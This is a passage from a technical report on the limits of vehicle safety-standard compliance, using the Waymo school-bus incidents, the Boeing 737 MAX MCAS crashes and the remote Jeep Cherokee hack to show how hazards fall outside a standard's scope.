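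They also need to know the edition. The first covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the second edition, also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles, so a heavy shuttle bus would be within the scope of only the second edition. That edition exempts systems already under development when it appeared, and ISO has since marked it for revision. Neither edition covers nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing has failed.

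Eclipse S-CORE's *ISO 26262* is a well-scoped compliance statement from an open-source project for vehicle software. It names the second edition of the standard and lists the parts that the project leaves out, with reasons. The hardware provider is responsible for part 5, and the system integrator, who builds the software into a vehicle, is responsible for parts 3 and 7. Part 3 contains the hazard analysis and risk assessment, so readers can easily see that an integrator who cites the project's compliance in a safety case still has to supply that analysis.

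The maker of the invented shuttle might begin with this claim:

> The shuttle is ISO 26262 certified and therefore safe.

The sentence does not identify the edition, the software release or the part of the vehicle that anyone examined. "Certified" leaves open who did the checking, and "therefore" conceals the premises that the standard applies, works and covers every hazard. A better version, also invented, would be:

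> Release 4.2 of the braking software, on controller B2, complies with ISO 26262:2018, parts 2 to 6, 8 and 9, at ASIL D. This claim excludes part 7, on production, operation and service, which we cover in a separate report. We tailored out the clause on qualifying existing software components because we wrote all the software for this product. We have met every requirement of part 6 except one, and an assessor from outside the company accepted our reasons for the exception on 3 March 2026. The claim applies to driverless shuttles travelling at up to 25 km/h on the hospital's roads. It supports the conclusion that malfunctions of the braking system pose no unreasonable risk there. It does not cover harm from braking that works as designed, or from attacks on the software.

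The second version is longer and less impressive, but a reviewer can check each sentence. Its last sentence also identifies two subjects on which the safety case needs other evidence.

### How far compliance can reduce the risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developers have applied their safety measures. When a standard covers some of a system's hazards and not others, it has two parts:

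Residual risk = (covered risk × share that the measures fail to remove) + uncovered risk

Suppose that without any of ISO 26262's measures, malfunctions of the shuttle's brakes would cause 100 harmful events per million hours. Another 4 happen when the shuttle brakes hard for something harmless. The standard covers the malfunctions but not the unnecessary braking. If compliance removes 99% of the covered risk, the residual risk is 100 × 0.01 + 4, or 5 events per million hours. The figures are invented, and the calculation treats every event as equally severe.

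| Covered risk removed | Covered risk left | Uncovered risk | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the target is 2 events per million hours, better compliance cannot meet it, because even perfect measures against malfunctions leave the 4 events from uncovered risk. Raising the share of malfunctions prevented from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine-tenths of those that remain, which could be very expensive and prevents only 0.9 events. Halving the uncovered risk would prevent 2. If the measures stay at 99%, the maker has to cut the uncovered risk from 4 events to 1 to meet the target.

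The uncovered hazards made up less than 4% of the original risk but make up 80% of what remains at the 99% level. This share grows as compliance improves, so a company with an excellent compliance record should expect most of its remaining risk to come from hazards outside the standard.

If the uncovered risk were 0.5 events instead of 4, compliance could determine whether the target is met. Removing 99% of the covered risk would leave 1.5 events in total and meet the target, while removing 98% would leave 2.5 and miss it. Whether compliance is enough therefore depends on the size of the uncovered risk, which no certificate of compliance includes.

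The formula also assumes that measures against covered hazards do not affect uncovered ones, but they can. For example, engineers might guard against faulty sensors by making the shuttle brake whenever two sensors disagree. If the sensors often disagree in heavy rain when neither is faulty, this change would reduce the harm from malfunctions but make more passengers fall during unnecessary braking.

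Developers can't justify entering zero for the uncovered risk just because they have never seen such an event. At 4 events per million hours, a 10,000-hour trial would have about a 96% chance of passing without one.

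## How to find the hazards a standard misses

Standards miss hazards in a few recurring ways. The scope may be too narrow, or the requirements may depend on an assumption that is false for the system. Parts that each comply may be dangerous in combination. The product or its surroundings may have changed since the standard was written, and some requirements do not suit the technology at all. A single accident can involve several of these problems, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes did.

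### A scope that is too narrow

A standard covers only some causes of harm, and developers who follow it may never look at the others. Four documents cover most of the dangers from a modern vehicle's electronics and software. ISO and SAE International, an engineering society, jointly published one of them, ISO/SAE 21434.

| Document | Causes of harm it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Faults and failures of electrical and electronic systems, including software | A broken sensor reports an empty road |
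| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | A working camera system takes a plastic bag for a child |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on the vehicle's electronics and software | An intruder sends a false braking command |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components, from faults or from insufficiencies | A trained detector overlooks a stop sign |

A standard's exclusions matter as much as its coverage. ISO 21448 excludes faults, which it leaves to ISO 26262, and attacks, which it leaves to security standards even when they invalidate an assumption in the safety case. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 covers eye damage from a laser sensor that is working as intended. ISO/SAE 21434 covers more than safety, so its users also rate financial loss, disruption and loss of privacy.

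Scope can also change between editions. In 2022 Adler and Klaes described ISO 21448 when it was still a publicly available specification (PAS). That version covered driver assistance systems and mentioned that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. ISO published the full standard later that year, and it also covers vehicles with no driver. If the safety case for a driverless shuttle cites the PAS, it cites a document written for a different kind of vehicle.

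ISO 21448 gives developers a way to think about hazards that nobody has found yet. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the vehicle behaves safely in them and whether developers know about them.

| | The vehicle behaves safely | The vehicle behaves unsafely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known scenario** | Area 1: confirm by testing | Area 2: change the design or restrict where the vehicle drives |
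| **Unknown scenario** | Area 4: no harm, but no evidence either | Area 3: search, using simulation, road tests and monitoring |

Suppose the developers of a driverless shuttle discover in a road test that low sun hides pedestrians from its camera. The scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. They add a radar and test again, and if the shuttle now stops in time, the scenario moves to area 1. The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 acceptably small. Developers can list the scenarios in area 2, but they can only estimate the size of area 3, for instance from how rarely further testing reveals a new hazardous scenario.

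That estimate is valid only while the software and the surroundings stay the same. Waymo's software change of August 2025 made some school-bus encounters unsafe without anyone at the company knowing, which put them in area 3. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, its monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September and its engineers identified the behaviour in October, so Waymo could not treat it as a known hazard until then.

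Choosing a standard with the wrong scope is a common mistake. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, collected faults they had seen in many safety cases, mainly for automated ground vehicles. An extract, *Pitfall: Arguing via Compliance with an Inappropriate Safety Standard* (2019), gives three tests of whether a standard is suitable: its domain, its scope and the level of integrity it assures. The US vehicle standards (FMVSS) fail the scope test for software because they mainly cover mechanical and electrical matters, and cover electronics only at a high level.

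Koopman and his co-authors are more critical of the internal software guidelines that some car makers have used in place of a public standard. Outsiders cannot scrutinise such guidelines, which often fall short of accepted practice in technically important ways. A company that relies on one could map it to a public standard, so that a reviewer can see what is missing. Koopman and his co-authors also reject some popular proxies for safety. For example, they think that knowing a system uses AUTOSAR, a common software framework for cars, is essentially no help in predicting whether the system is safe. These are the judgements of experienced reviewers, who did not count how often each mistake occurs or leads to harm.

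A reviewer can often spot a scope problem by reading the hazard analysis without consulting the standard. If every entry begins with something breaking, the analysts have probably looked only for faults. The list of exclusions at the front of the standard is also worth reading line by line.

### Waymo's school-bus problem after the recall

No federal vehicle standard applies to Waymo's school-bus problem, so investigators have judged it against traffic law. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation that October, describes the problem as "traffic safety violations". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo that December, says the agency was investigating whether the system could follow traffic safety laws about school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on Waymo's later recall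 for driving into flooded lanes, also lists no breached standard, and the field for one is blank.

Of the voluntary standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to covering a car that misjudges whether it is in a school bus's way, because it addresses functional insufficiencies and this is one. But it has no requirement about school buses, only a general one to search for situations that could trigger unsafe behaviour.

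Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks after the first known event. On 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

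The hazard was the same as before, but this time the car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer. Engineers who had defined the hazard as "the software wrongly predicts that the car is in the way" could have eliminated that cause and still missed this one. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance where it can lead to a hazard, so a developer who applied the standard thoroughly would have had to consider mistakes by the remote assistants.

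The cause of the other incidents is still uncertain. NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into the recall covers 2,895 vehicles and is also meant to determine why cars kept passing buses after the fix, according to Reuters. The NTSB's separate investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

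Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that he was confident its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers do. He noted that human drivers in Austin had more than 10,000 recorded violations a year, while Waymo's cars had about two dozen at the time. The comparison means little without the number of encounters, because there are far more human drivers. Even if he is right, better average performance may not make the cars acceptably safe. In slides on safety cases, Koopman (2024) listed "no recallable behaviors" as a condition for acceptable safety that applies even if the net risk is fine. NHTSA's power to order a recall for a defect in an otherwise safe vehicle is based on much the same idea.

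### Assumptions that fail

Many safety standards let developers assume that somebody or something outside the system will limit the harm from a failure. The developers then assign the failure a lower severity, so the standard requires less rigour. If the assumption is false, they can meet every later requirement and still have done too little, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when the angle reading from a single sensor was too high. If the pilots countered it and the reading stayed high, it acted again after five seconds.

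Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated without cause and rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four assumptions behind that assessment, which Boeing based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and used for all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it with the normal controls without a special procedure.
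- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce any heavy force on the controls.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for such a failure.

Boeing's engineers tested how pilots would respond to MCAS by moving the stabiliser in a flight simulator at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which could set off MCAS and several alarms at once. In a real aircraft, such a fault made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

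Three crews faced that combination. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed the pattern, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX apparently switched off the electric trim as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that they later switched it back on. MCAS activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

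The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts, and Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air accident reached a similar conclusion. FAA guidance had suggested that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. One crew did save the aircraft, so the response Boeing expected was possible. A safety case that relies on that response needs to show that nearly every crew would manage it under the conditions the failure creates.

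After the second crash, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the certification. The panel's chair warned in a letter in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that regulations cannot address every scenario in complex systems, so "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". Some panel members recommended that the FAA promote a culture in which companies focus first on making a safe product, which then complies with the regulations. The chair also credited the certification process with a major role in a record of about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

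*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, goes further and argues that two crashes of "a compliant airplane" prove that the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

That argument assumes the MAX fully complied, which is unclear. JATR found the documents so fragmented that it was difficult to tell, and its members asked the FAA to re-examine compliance with three regulations. US rules also already required that the crew be able to understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when there are several at once. The MAX is therefore poor evidence that a fully compliant aircraft type can crash twice, but much better evidence that a manufacturer and its regulator can both accept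 a false assumption because it appears in official guidance.

Standards written for cars with drivers can assume that a driver is there to prevent harm. For example, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm. If a brake fault could kill someone, severity scores 3, and if the situation arises on most trips, exposure scores 4. If a driver could easily stop the vehicle with a second brake, difficulty of avoidance scores 1, and the total of 8 gives ASIL B. If the vehicle has no driver and nobody else can intervene, difficulty of avoidance scores 3, and the total of 10 gives the stricter ASIL D. A developer who bought the brake with an ASIL B certificate would then have a component built to too low a grade for the driverless vehicle.

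*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black) warns that a safety case has to cover failures in the rest of the vehicle as well as in the automation. It suggests treating defects reported in comparable production cars as credible because they have already happened, such as sudden acceleration, slow brakes, and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction. Human drivers also do work that nobody wrote down as a requirement. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a set of slides from a later talk, asks who or what prevents abuse of an autonomous system, and who or what takes over when it leaves the environment it was built for.

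Reviewers can find assumptions about people in a safety case by searching for phrases such as "the driver will", "the operator notices" and "trained staff". For each assumption, they should ask how the hazard's severity rating would change if the assumption were false. An assumption that lowers the rating from catastrophic to major needs about as much evidence as the equipment that would otherwise be needed to lower it.

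### Compliant parts that are unsafe together

A standard is much easier to write for one component than for every combination in which people might use it. An assessor who checks each function separately does not check whether any two interfere with each other. A system with 10 functions has 45 pairs that could interfere, and one with 50 has 1,225.

On the MAX, the stick shaker, the airspeed and altitude alerts and MCAS each responded to the false sensor reading largely as designed. Together they gave the pilots too much to interpret while MCAS pushed the nose down. JATR found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it gave the FAA. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without enough analysis of whether they still applied.

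Both known causes of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses involved interactions between parts of the system. In one, the features for making way for buses and the new prediction method may each have been reasonable, but together they sent cars past the stop arm. In the other, in January, the car was right to stop and ask for help, but its software then followed a wrong answer. Testers who gave the car only correct answers would not have found this problem.

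Analysts cannot study 1,225 pairs equally closely, but these cases suggest where to begin. Functions that depend on the same input can go wrong at once, as they did on the MAX. Functions that control the same movement can give conflicting commands, as when one part of a car's software commands it to wait and another commands it to go. A person who deals with several functions can become overloaded or misinformed.

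Adler and Klaes propose connecting the assurance cases of the different suppliers. Each supplier states what its component guarantees and what it needs from others, and the manufacturer checks that every need matches a guarantee. For the shuttle, the braking system might need an obstacle's position within a tenth of a second, while the camera supplier guarantees it only within three tenths. Both components could have valid certificates, and the mismatch would appear only when somebody compared the two statements. Suppliers may want to keep the contents of their assurance cases secret, which limits the method. Adler and Klaes also point out that organisations know different things and so can find different counterarguments, which is a good reason not to let the supplier be the only reviewer.

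One warning sign is a set of certificates with no hazard analysis for the whole system. Another is an interface that nobody is responsible for, such as the one between a vehicle and the people who assist it remotely.

### A changed product or a changed world

A compliance assessment compares a product at one point in time with a standard written earlier. Either the assessment or the standard can become out of date even if everyone follows the rules.

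The original 737 was certified in 1967, and the FAA approved the MAX as a modified version of it in 2017. Under the US Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer of a modified aircraft must show that the changed parts, and the areas they affect, comply with the rules. It does not have to reassess the rest, and in some circumstances it can use older rules. The MAX was therefore certified under a mixture of regulations, some from 1967 and others from around 2012, when Boeing applied. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, and that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how the systems fitted together, or human factors.

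Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It first designed the system for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after a revision in March 2016 and did not change the rating. But JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the design evolved. Both findings can be true, because a team can repeat a test after a change but keep the assumption that made the test too easy.

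Software changes much faster than aircraft. Waymo's defect first appeared in a release that most of its cars received in mid-September 2025, and the first known event came within about a week, too soon for any standards committee to have reacted. The change was also in a different part of the software from the features that sent the cars past the bus, so engineers who reviewed only the prediction method might have seen nothing wrong.

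A product's surroundings can change even when the product stays the same. Adler and Klaes describe mobile robots in open work yards, which have to swerve around bicycles and many other moving objects. If engineers do not know about some type of moving object, the robot may respond to it with the wrong manoeuvre. A hospital shuttle could have the same problem if staff began riding electric scooters between buildings a year after the developers finished their hazard analysis.

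A reviewer can look for this kind of gap by comparing the dates of the standard's edition, the hazard analysis, the current software release and the latest change to where or how people use the system. If the hazard analysis is older than the software, someone has to explain why its conclusions still hold after each change. A "no impact" entry in the change record deserves scrutiny if only the team that made the change approved it.

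### Requirements that do not fit the technology

A standard may cover the right hazard but prescribe measures that are of little use for the technology involved. For example, testing software for statement coverage means running every line of the program at least once. This is useful for ordinary code, where an untested line may contain a mistake. In a typical image-recognition neural network, a single picture can cause nearly every line to run, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers and hardly at all on which lines run. The developers could therefore report almost complete coverage without knowing whether the network recognises a child in the rain.

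Adler and Klaes argue more generally that the tables of measures in IEC 61508 were designed for conventional programming. Engineers use these tables to choose suitable measures for a function's safety integrity level (SIL), and different combinations can satisfy the same level. But developers of a machine-learning model collect data and train the model instead of writing out its rules, so they need other ways to avoid, remove, tolerate and predict faults.

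Adler and Klaes doubt that adding new tables of measures for machine learning to the standards would work, because the new measures ought to be as effective as the old ones at the same level, and the standards do not define how effective the old ones are.

The comparison of models' error rates with the SIL 4 target makes complete systems look somewhat worse than they are, because the error rate of a model that classifies single images differs from the failure rate of the safety function that uses it. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100, and the shuttle fails to brake only if the model misses the same pedestrian in three images in a row. If the errors were independent, that would happen once in a million encounters. In practice they are not independent, since low sun or an unusual coat can cause all three errors. Developers would have to measure how often the errors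 occur together, because they cannot look that number up in a table of measures.

Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with an assurance case. Its writers would first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's mistakes as far as reasonably practicable. They would argue that the model itself is good enough only after those two steps. Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, but did not test whether the method leads to safer machines. The workshop also brought out practical objections: there are no agreed criteria for accepting such a case, few people know both safety engineering and data science, and working through a checklist can be faster and cheaper.

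Their argument still leaves existing standards useful for systems that contain AI, because the shuttle's brakes, wiring and conventional software need the ordinary measures. Reviewers should be suspicious when developers meet a requirement only by analogy, such as by treating training data as "source code", or when they mark a large share of the clauses as inapplicable. In both cases, the reviewer can ask what the requirement was meant to prevent and what now prevents it.

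### A procedure for finding the gaps

The five problems suggest an order of work for anyone who has to write or judge a safety case:

1. Identify the hazards from the system itself, before consulting the standard.
2. Match each hazard to the clauses that address it.
3. List the hazards that have no clause.
4. Check the assumptions behind the clauses that remain.

People who begin with a standard's list of topics tend to find hazards that fit the list. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead with the actions that the system can command. For each action, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to perform it, to perform it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the action "move off after a stop", asking when it would be dangerous to perform it leads analysts to consider a car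 that moves off while children are crossing, whatever the cause.

The analysts should also read the relevant traffic laws, recalls of similar vehicles, complaints and citations. They should watch what human drivers or operators do in the same job. At least one person on the team should come from outside the project, such as a hospital minibus driver, who will know about hazards that software engineers might not think of.

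Analysts matching hazards to clauses should distinguish clauses that prescribe a measure from those that only require developers to look for problems. ISO 21448 requires a search for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, so almost any functional insufficiency can be matched to it. Such a match shows only that developers should have looked for the hazard, so the safety case must still include what they found. The following table uses invented hazards for the hospital shuttle, whose maker applies ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434.

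| Hazard | Closest clause | What the clause provides | What the safety case still needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The brakes fail because a controller chip fails | ISO 26262, part 5, clauses 8 and 9 | Criteria for random hardware failures | Confirmation that the ASIL does not rely on a driver |
| The shuttle brakes hard for a plastic bag and passengers fall | ISO 21448, clause 7 | A search for triggering conditions | Test results on how often this happens and how many people fall |
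| A remote assistant wrongly confirms that a crossing is clear | ISO 21448, clause 7 | A search for triggering conditions | The assistants' error rate, and a check by the shuttle before it moves |
| An intruder sends a false braking command | ISO/SAE 21434, clause 15 | Methods for analysing threats | Evidence that the chosen protections work |
| The shuttle waits for a pedestrian and blocks an ambulance | None | Nothing specific | A separate argument, with rules agreed with the hospital |

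The blocked ambulance is the only hazard that no clause covers, but the clauses for three others require little more than an analysis. If the maker counted those three as fully covered, it would overestimate what compliance had achieved. The brake failure has the strongest coverage, but its ASIL could still be wrong if the supplier assumed a driver would be present.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) develops a comparable table for AI components and applies it to a driverless regional train. It starts with published lists of weaknesses in AI systems, such as poor robustness or inaccurate data labels, and breaks each weakness down until engineers can test for it. For a train, robustness includes performing reliably in fog or heavy rain. Each entry gives a yes-or-no requirement and the measures that provide evidence for it, so engineers can see which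 weaknesses have no measure. The table is a good way to check an AI component for known weaknesses, but it would not reveal the blocked ambulance, because that hazard comes from how the hospital uses its roads.

The last step, checking assumptions, is best done by someone who did not choose the clauses. For each clause, the reviewer writes down what has to be true for the measure it requires to work, then looks for evidence of it in the actual system. If there is none, the reviewer adds the hazard to the list of gaps, even though a clause addresses it.

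New safety measures also need their own rows. If the maker programs the shuttle to move out of an ambulance's way, the shuttle could move while a pedestrian is still crossing, a conflict similar to the one that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses. When a software release changes how the shuttle predicts other road users' behavior, the team has to reopen every row whose reasoning depends on those predictions, including rows for functions the release did not change.

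## What the British Standards Institution recommends

BSI has published two documents on safety cases for road vehicles. PAS 11281 is a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected road transport, including vehicles, roadside equipment, repair workshops and digital services. PAS 1881 is a specification for safety cases covering trials of automated vehicles. Both call for a safety case as well as compliance with other standards.

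### Compliance as evidence under PAS 11281

In the 2018 edition of PAS 11281, BSI explains that an organisation might use compliance with the document to show due diligence in a commercial deal, or as evidence in an assurance case. Clause 4 shows what else the assurance case needs. It recommends that the developer of a safety-relevant product should:

1. follow the safety process in an accepted standard, such as ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 (clause 4.1.3);
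2. assess how security risks could affect safety, and derive requirements from the result (4.2);
3. test the product's security, and have independent people judge whether threats to it pose unacceptable risks to safety (4.4);
4. produce an assurance case that justifies the claim that the product is adequately safe, taking threats into account (4.5).

Complying with ISO 26262 completes only the first step. That standard covers faults, so the second and third steps supply evidence about attacks. The assurance case has to combine all this evidence and cover the product's whole life, from concept to decommissioning.

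The risk assessment should consider at least four types of attack: technical attacks such as hacking, deception of staff, tampering in the supply chain, and physical damage. It should also cover people who cause harm unintentionally. For example, a criminal who wants only money could plant ransomware in a hospital's fleet computer and leave a driverless shuttle stranded in front of the ambulance bay.

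The amount of independent scrutiny should depend on how vulnerable and safety-critical the system is, and on the threats it faces. BSI warns that the independence required by ISO 26262 may not be enough. "Independent" reviewers can still be colleagues from another team, so a reader of the assurance case should find out who the reviewers were.

A claim of compliance with PAS 11281, like one with ISO 26262, should list what the developers left out. PAS 11281 lets them omit a measure whose cost is out of proportion to its benefit, provided they record the reason. Of two companies that claim compliance, one may therefore have carried out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system, while the other recorded a reason for not doing one.

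Citing compliance as evidence in an assurance case risks a circular argument here too, because clause 4.5 recommends producing that same assurance case. Developers can avoid this by citing the results of particular clauses, such as the penetration test report, instead of compliance as a whole.

ISO 26262's definition of a safety case has moved towards an argument for safety. According to BSI, the first edition defined a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and satisfied. A 2016 draft of the second edition defined it as an argument that functional safety is achieved. The new wording makes it harder to pass off a list of satisfied requirements as a safety case.

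### The 2026 revision

BSI released a new edition of PAS 11281 in April 2026, and a safety case written now should cite that edition. BSI says it revised the document to draw on an analysis of security standards and to align it with its other standards for connected and automated vehicles. PAS 11281 remains a code of practice for the whole connected road system. It covers cyber, cyber-physical and physical security risks, including small weaknesses that become serious because many systems depend on each other. The clause and annex numbers given here are from the 2018 edition, so anyone citing them should check them against the new text.

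After the 2018 edition of PAS 11281, United Nations Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity came into force in January 2021, and ISO/SAE 21434 followed that August. In *PAS 11281*, Stroud (2026) compares the PAS with ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/SAE 21434 provides a general framework for managing risk but no guidance on specific protections, while the PAS gives concrete advice on protections and also covers systems outside the vehicle. Stroud was a technical author of the 2018 edition, so this is an insider's view of what the PAS contributes.

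Stroud also quotes a proposed guide to interpreting Regulation 155, which suggests that manufacturers may use the PAS and other standards on claims, arguments and evidence to justify their design decisions. The PAS would then be one optional way to support an application for approval.

BSI's consultation draft of the new edition broadly divides the work between security managers, who identify the threat, the weakness and possible protections, and safety managers, who assess the consequences and manage the risk. The draft covers cameras that read road signs, because a sign is information that reaches the vehicle from outside. It excludes the security of the networks that carry messages to the vehicle. If the final text keeps this exclusion, a safety case for a shuttle that depends on remote assistance will need separate evidence about the network.

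### Why a conventional safety analysis may fall short

Annex A of the 2018 edition explains how attacks can undermine an otherwise careful safety analysis. According to BSI, attacks typically do not create new unsafe states, but they change how likely the existing ones are and can make hazards plausible that analysts had dismissed as "incredible". Random faults are very unlikely to disable a car's brakes just as it accelerates by itself, but an attacker can cause both. The hazard list may therefore look complete when it is not. It will include "loss of braking", with causes such as a fluid leak or a failed chip, but may omit a false command as a cause.

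Attacks can also invalidate the assumption that safety measures fail independently. Suppose a shuttle has two obstacle sensors, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. But if both run the same software, and an attacker disables that software once in a million hours, the shuttle loses both sensors about 100 times as often as the first calculation predicts. A third sensor with the same software would hardly help. These figures are invented, but they illustrate BSI's advice to allow for the additional opportunities for attack when calculating how much safety a redundant system adds.

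The third problem is that threats change. A conventional analysis is based on the assumption that the events that start an accident are well understood and stay roughly as frequent as before. Attackers learn and share tools, so an attack that once needed an expert may later need only a downloaded tool. That makes it hard to estimate the frequency of attacks with any confidence.

BSI suggests describing the attacker's capability instead, and cites a five-level scale from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. At level 4, a well-organised criminal group can spend several person-weeks trying to break into a system and use every publicly available tool. At level 5, a hostile state can spend several person-years, develop its own attack methods and recruit insiders. The shuttle's maker might claim that the braking system withstands attacks up to level 4, and plan separately for detecting and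 recovering from stronger ones. Reviewers can test that claim more easily than "the system is secure". But the claim can become false if somebody publishes a new tool, even if the shuttle hasn't changed. BSI therefore recommends reviewing assurance cases every year, and more often when threats change quickly.

MISRA C, a set of guidelines for writing critical software in the C programming language, is an example of a safety standard that needed amending for this reason. A comparison with a secure coding standard showed that the 2012 edition already covered most of the secure coding rules, but the comparison still led to a security amendment. The amendment includes an explicit instruction to check the validity of values received from external sources. BSI infers that the guidelines were not adequately secure without it. Developers could comply with the original edition and still trust a malicious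 input if their safety requirements had not anticipated one.

### How an attack can change an integrity level

BSI warns that an ASIL assigned with random failures in mind may be too low once developers consider attacks. The table reuses the example of the car whose driver can easily stop with a second brake if the main one fails. The standard calls the score for how hard harm is to avoid "controllability".

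| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main brake fails because of a fault | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| An attacker disables the main brake and distracts the driver with false alarms | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| An attacker disables both brakes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The driver, the car and the possible injuries are the same in each row. Only controllability changes, which raises the level from B to D.

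The exposure score can be misleading too. If a fault is dangerous only in an uncommon situation, exposure might score 2. With the highest scores for severity and controllability, the total is 8, or ASIL B. But an attacker can wait for that situation, so its rarity no longer gives much protection. The severity score already reaches its maximum of 3 when one person is likely to die, so the total would be the same for an attack on 10,000 cars at once.

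Raising the level would not necessarily solve the problem. ASIL D requires more rigorous development and fewer random failures, but a highly reliable brake controller will still carry out a false command. Developers may reduce the risk more by preventing such commands from reaching the brakes, and the safety case then needs evidence that this protection works. If they scored every connected function for the worst imaginable attack, a large share would reach ASIL D, and the levels would no longer help them decide where to focus. Rescoring is more useful for identifying the functions that most need protection from attack.

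### The Jeep Cherokee hack

By 2015, security researchers had shown several times that they could affect a car's physical systems by sending messages on its internal network. Critics replied that an attacker would need close physical access to the car. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, showed that such access was unnecessary by remotely taking control of some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

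A reporter from *Wired* drove the Jeep on a highway while the two researchers attacked it from miles away. Fortune (2015) reported that the researchers' software could send commands through the entertainment system to the steering, brakes and transmission. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, said that some of these entertainment systems accepted connections over the Sprint mobile network. The cars' safety systems reduced the effects of such an attack but could not completely prevent it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015).

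An engineer analysing faults has little reason to treat a music player as a danger to the brakes, but the car's internal network connects them. BSI explains in Annex E that attacks that reach one device through another typically exploit the trust between devices on this network. Any device can send a safety-related message to any other, and the receiving device acts on it, so an attack can affect the brakes even when they have no fault.

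There are several ways to protect the network, and each has a difficulty:

- Developers can separate the entertainment system from the brakes. But it may need the car's speed to adjust the volume of the music, so some connection has to remain. A one-way gateway can let the speed out without letting commands in.
- They can require proof of who sent a message. But a message on a common type of car network, called CAN, carries only 8 bytes, too few for a digital signature.
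- They can monitor the network for unusual traffic. But the car then has to respond safely to an alarm, possibly at motorway speed.

The Jeep case is strong evidence that analysts have to study the connections between components, including components with no safety function. It does not show that ISO 26262 fails to control faults. It also does not show how often criminals attack cars this way, since the attackers were researchers giving a demonstration.

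### Combining evidence about components

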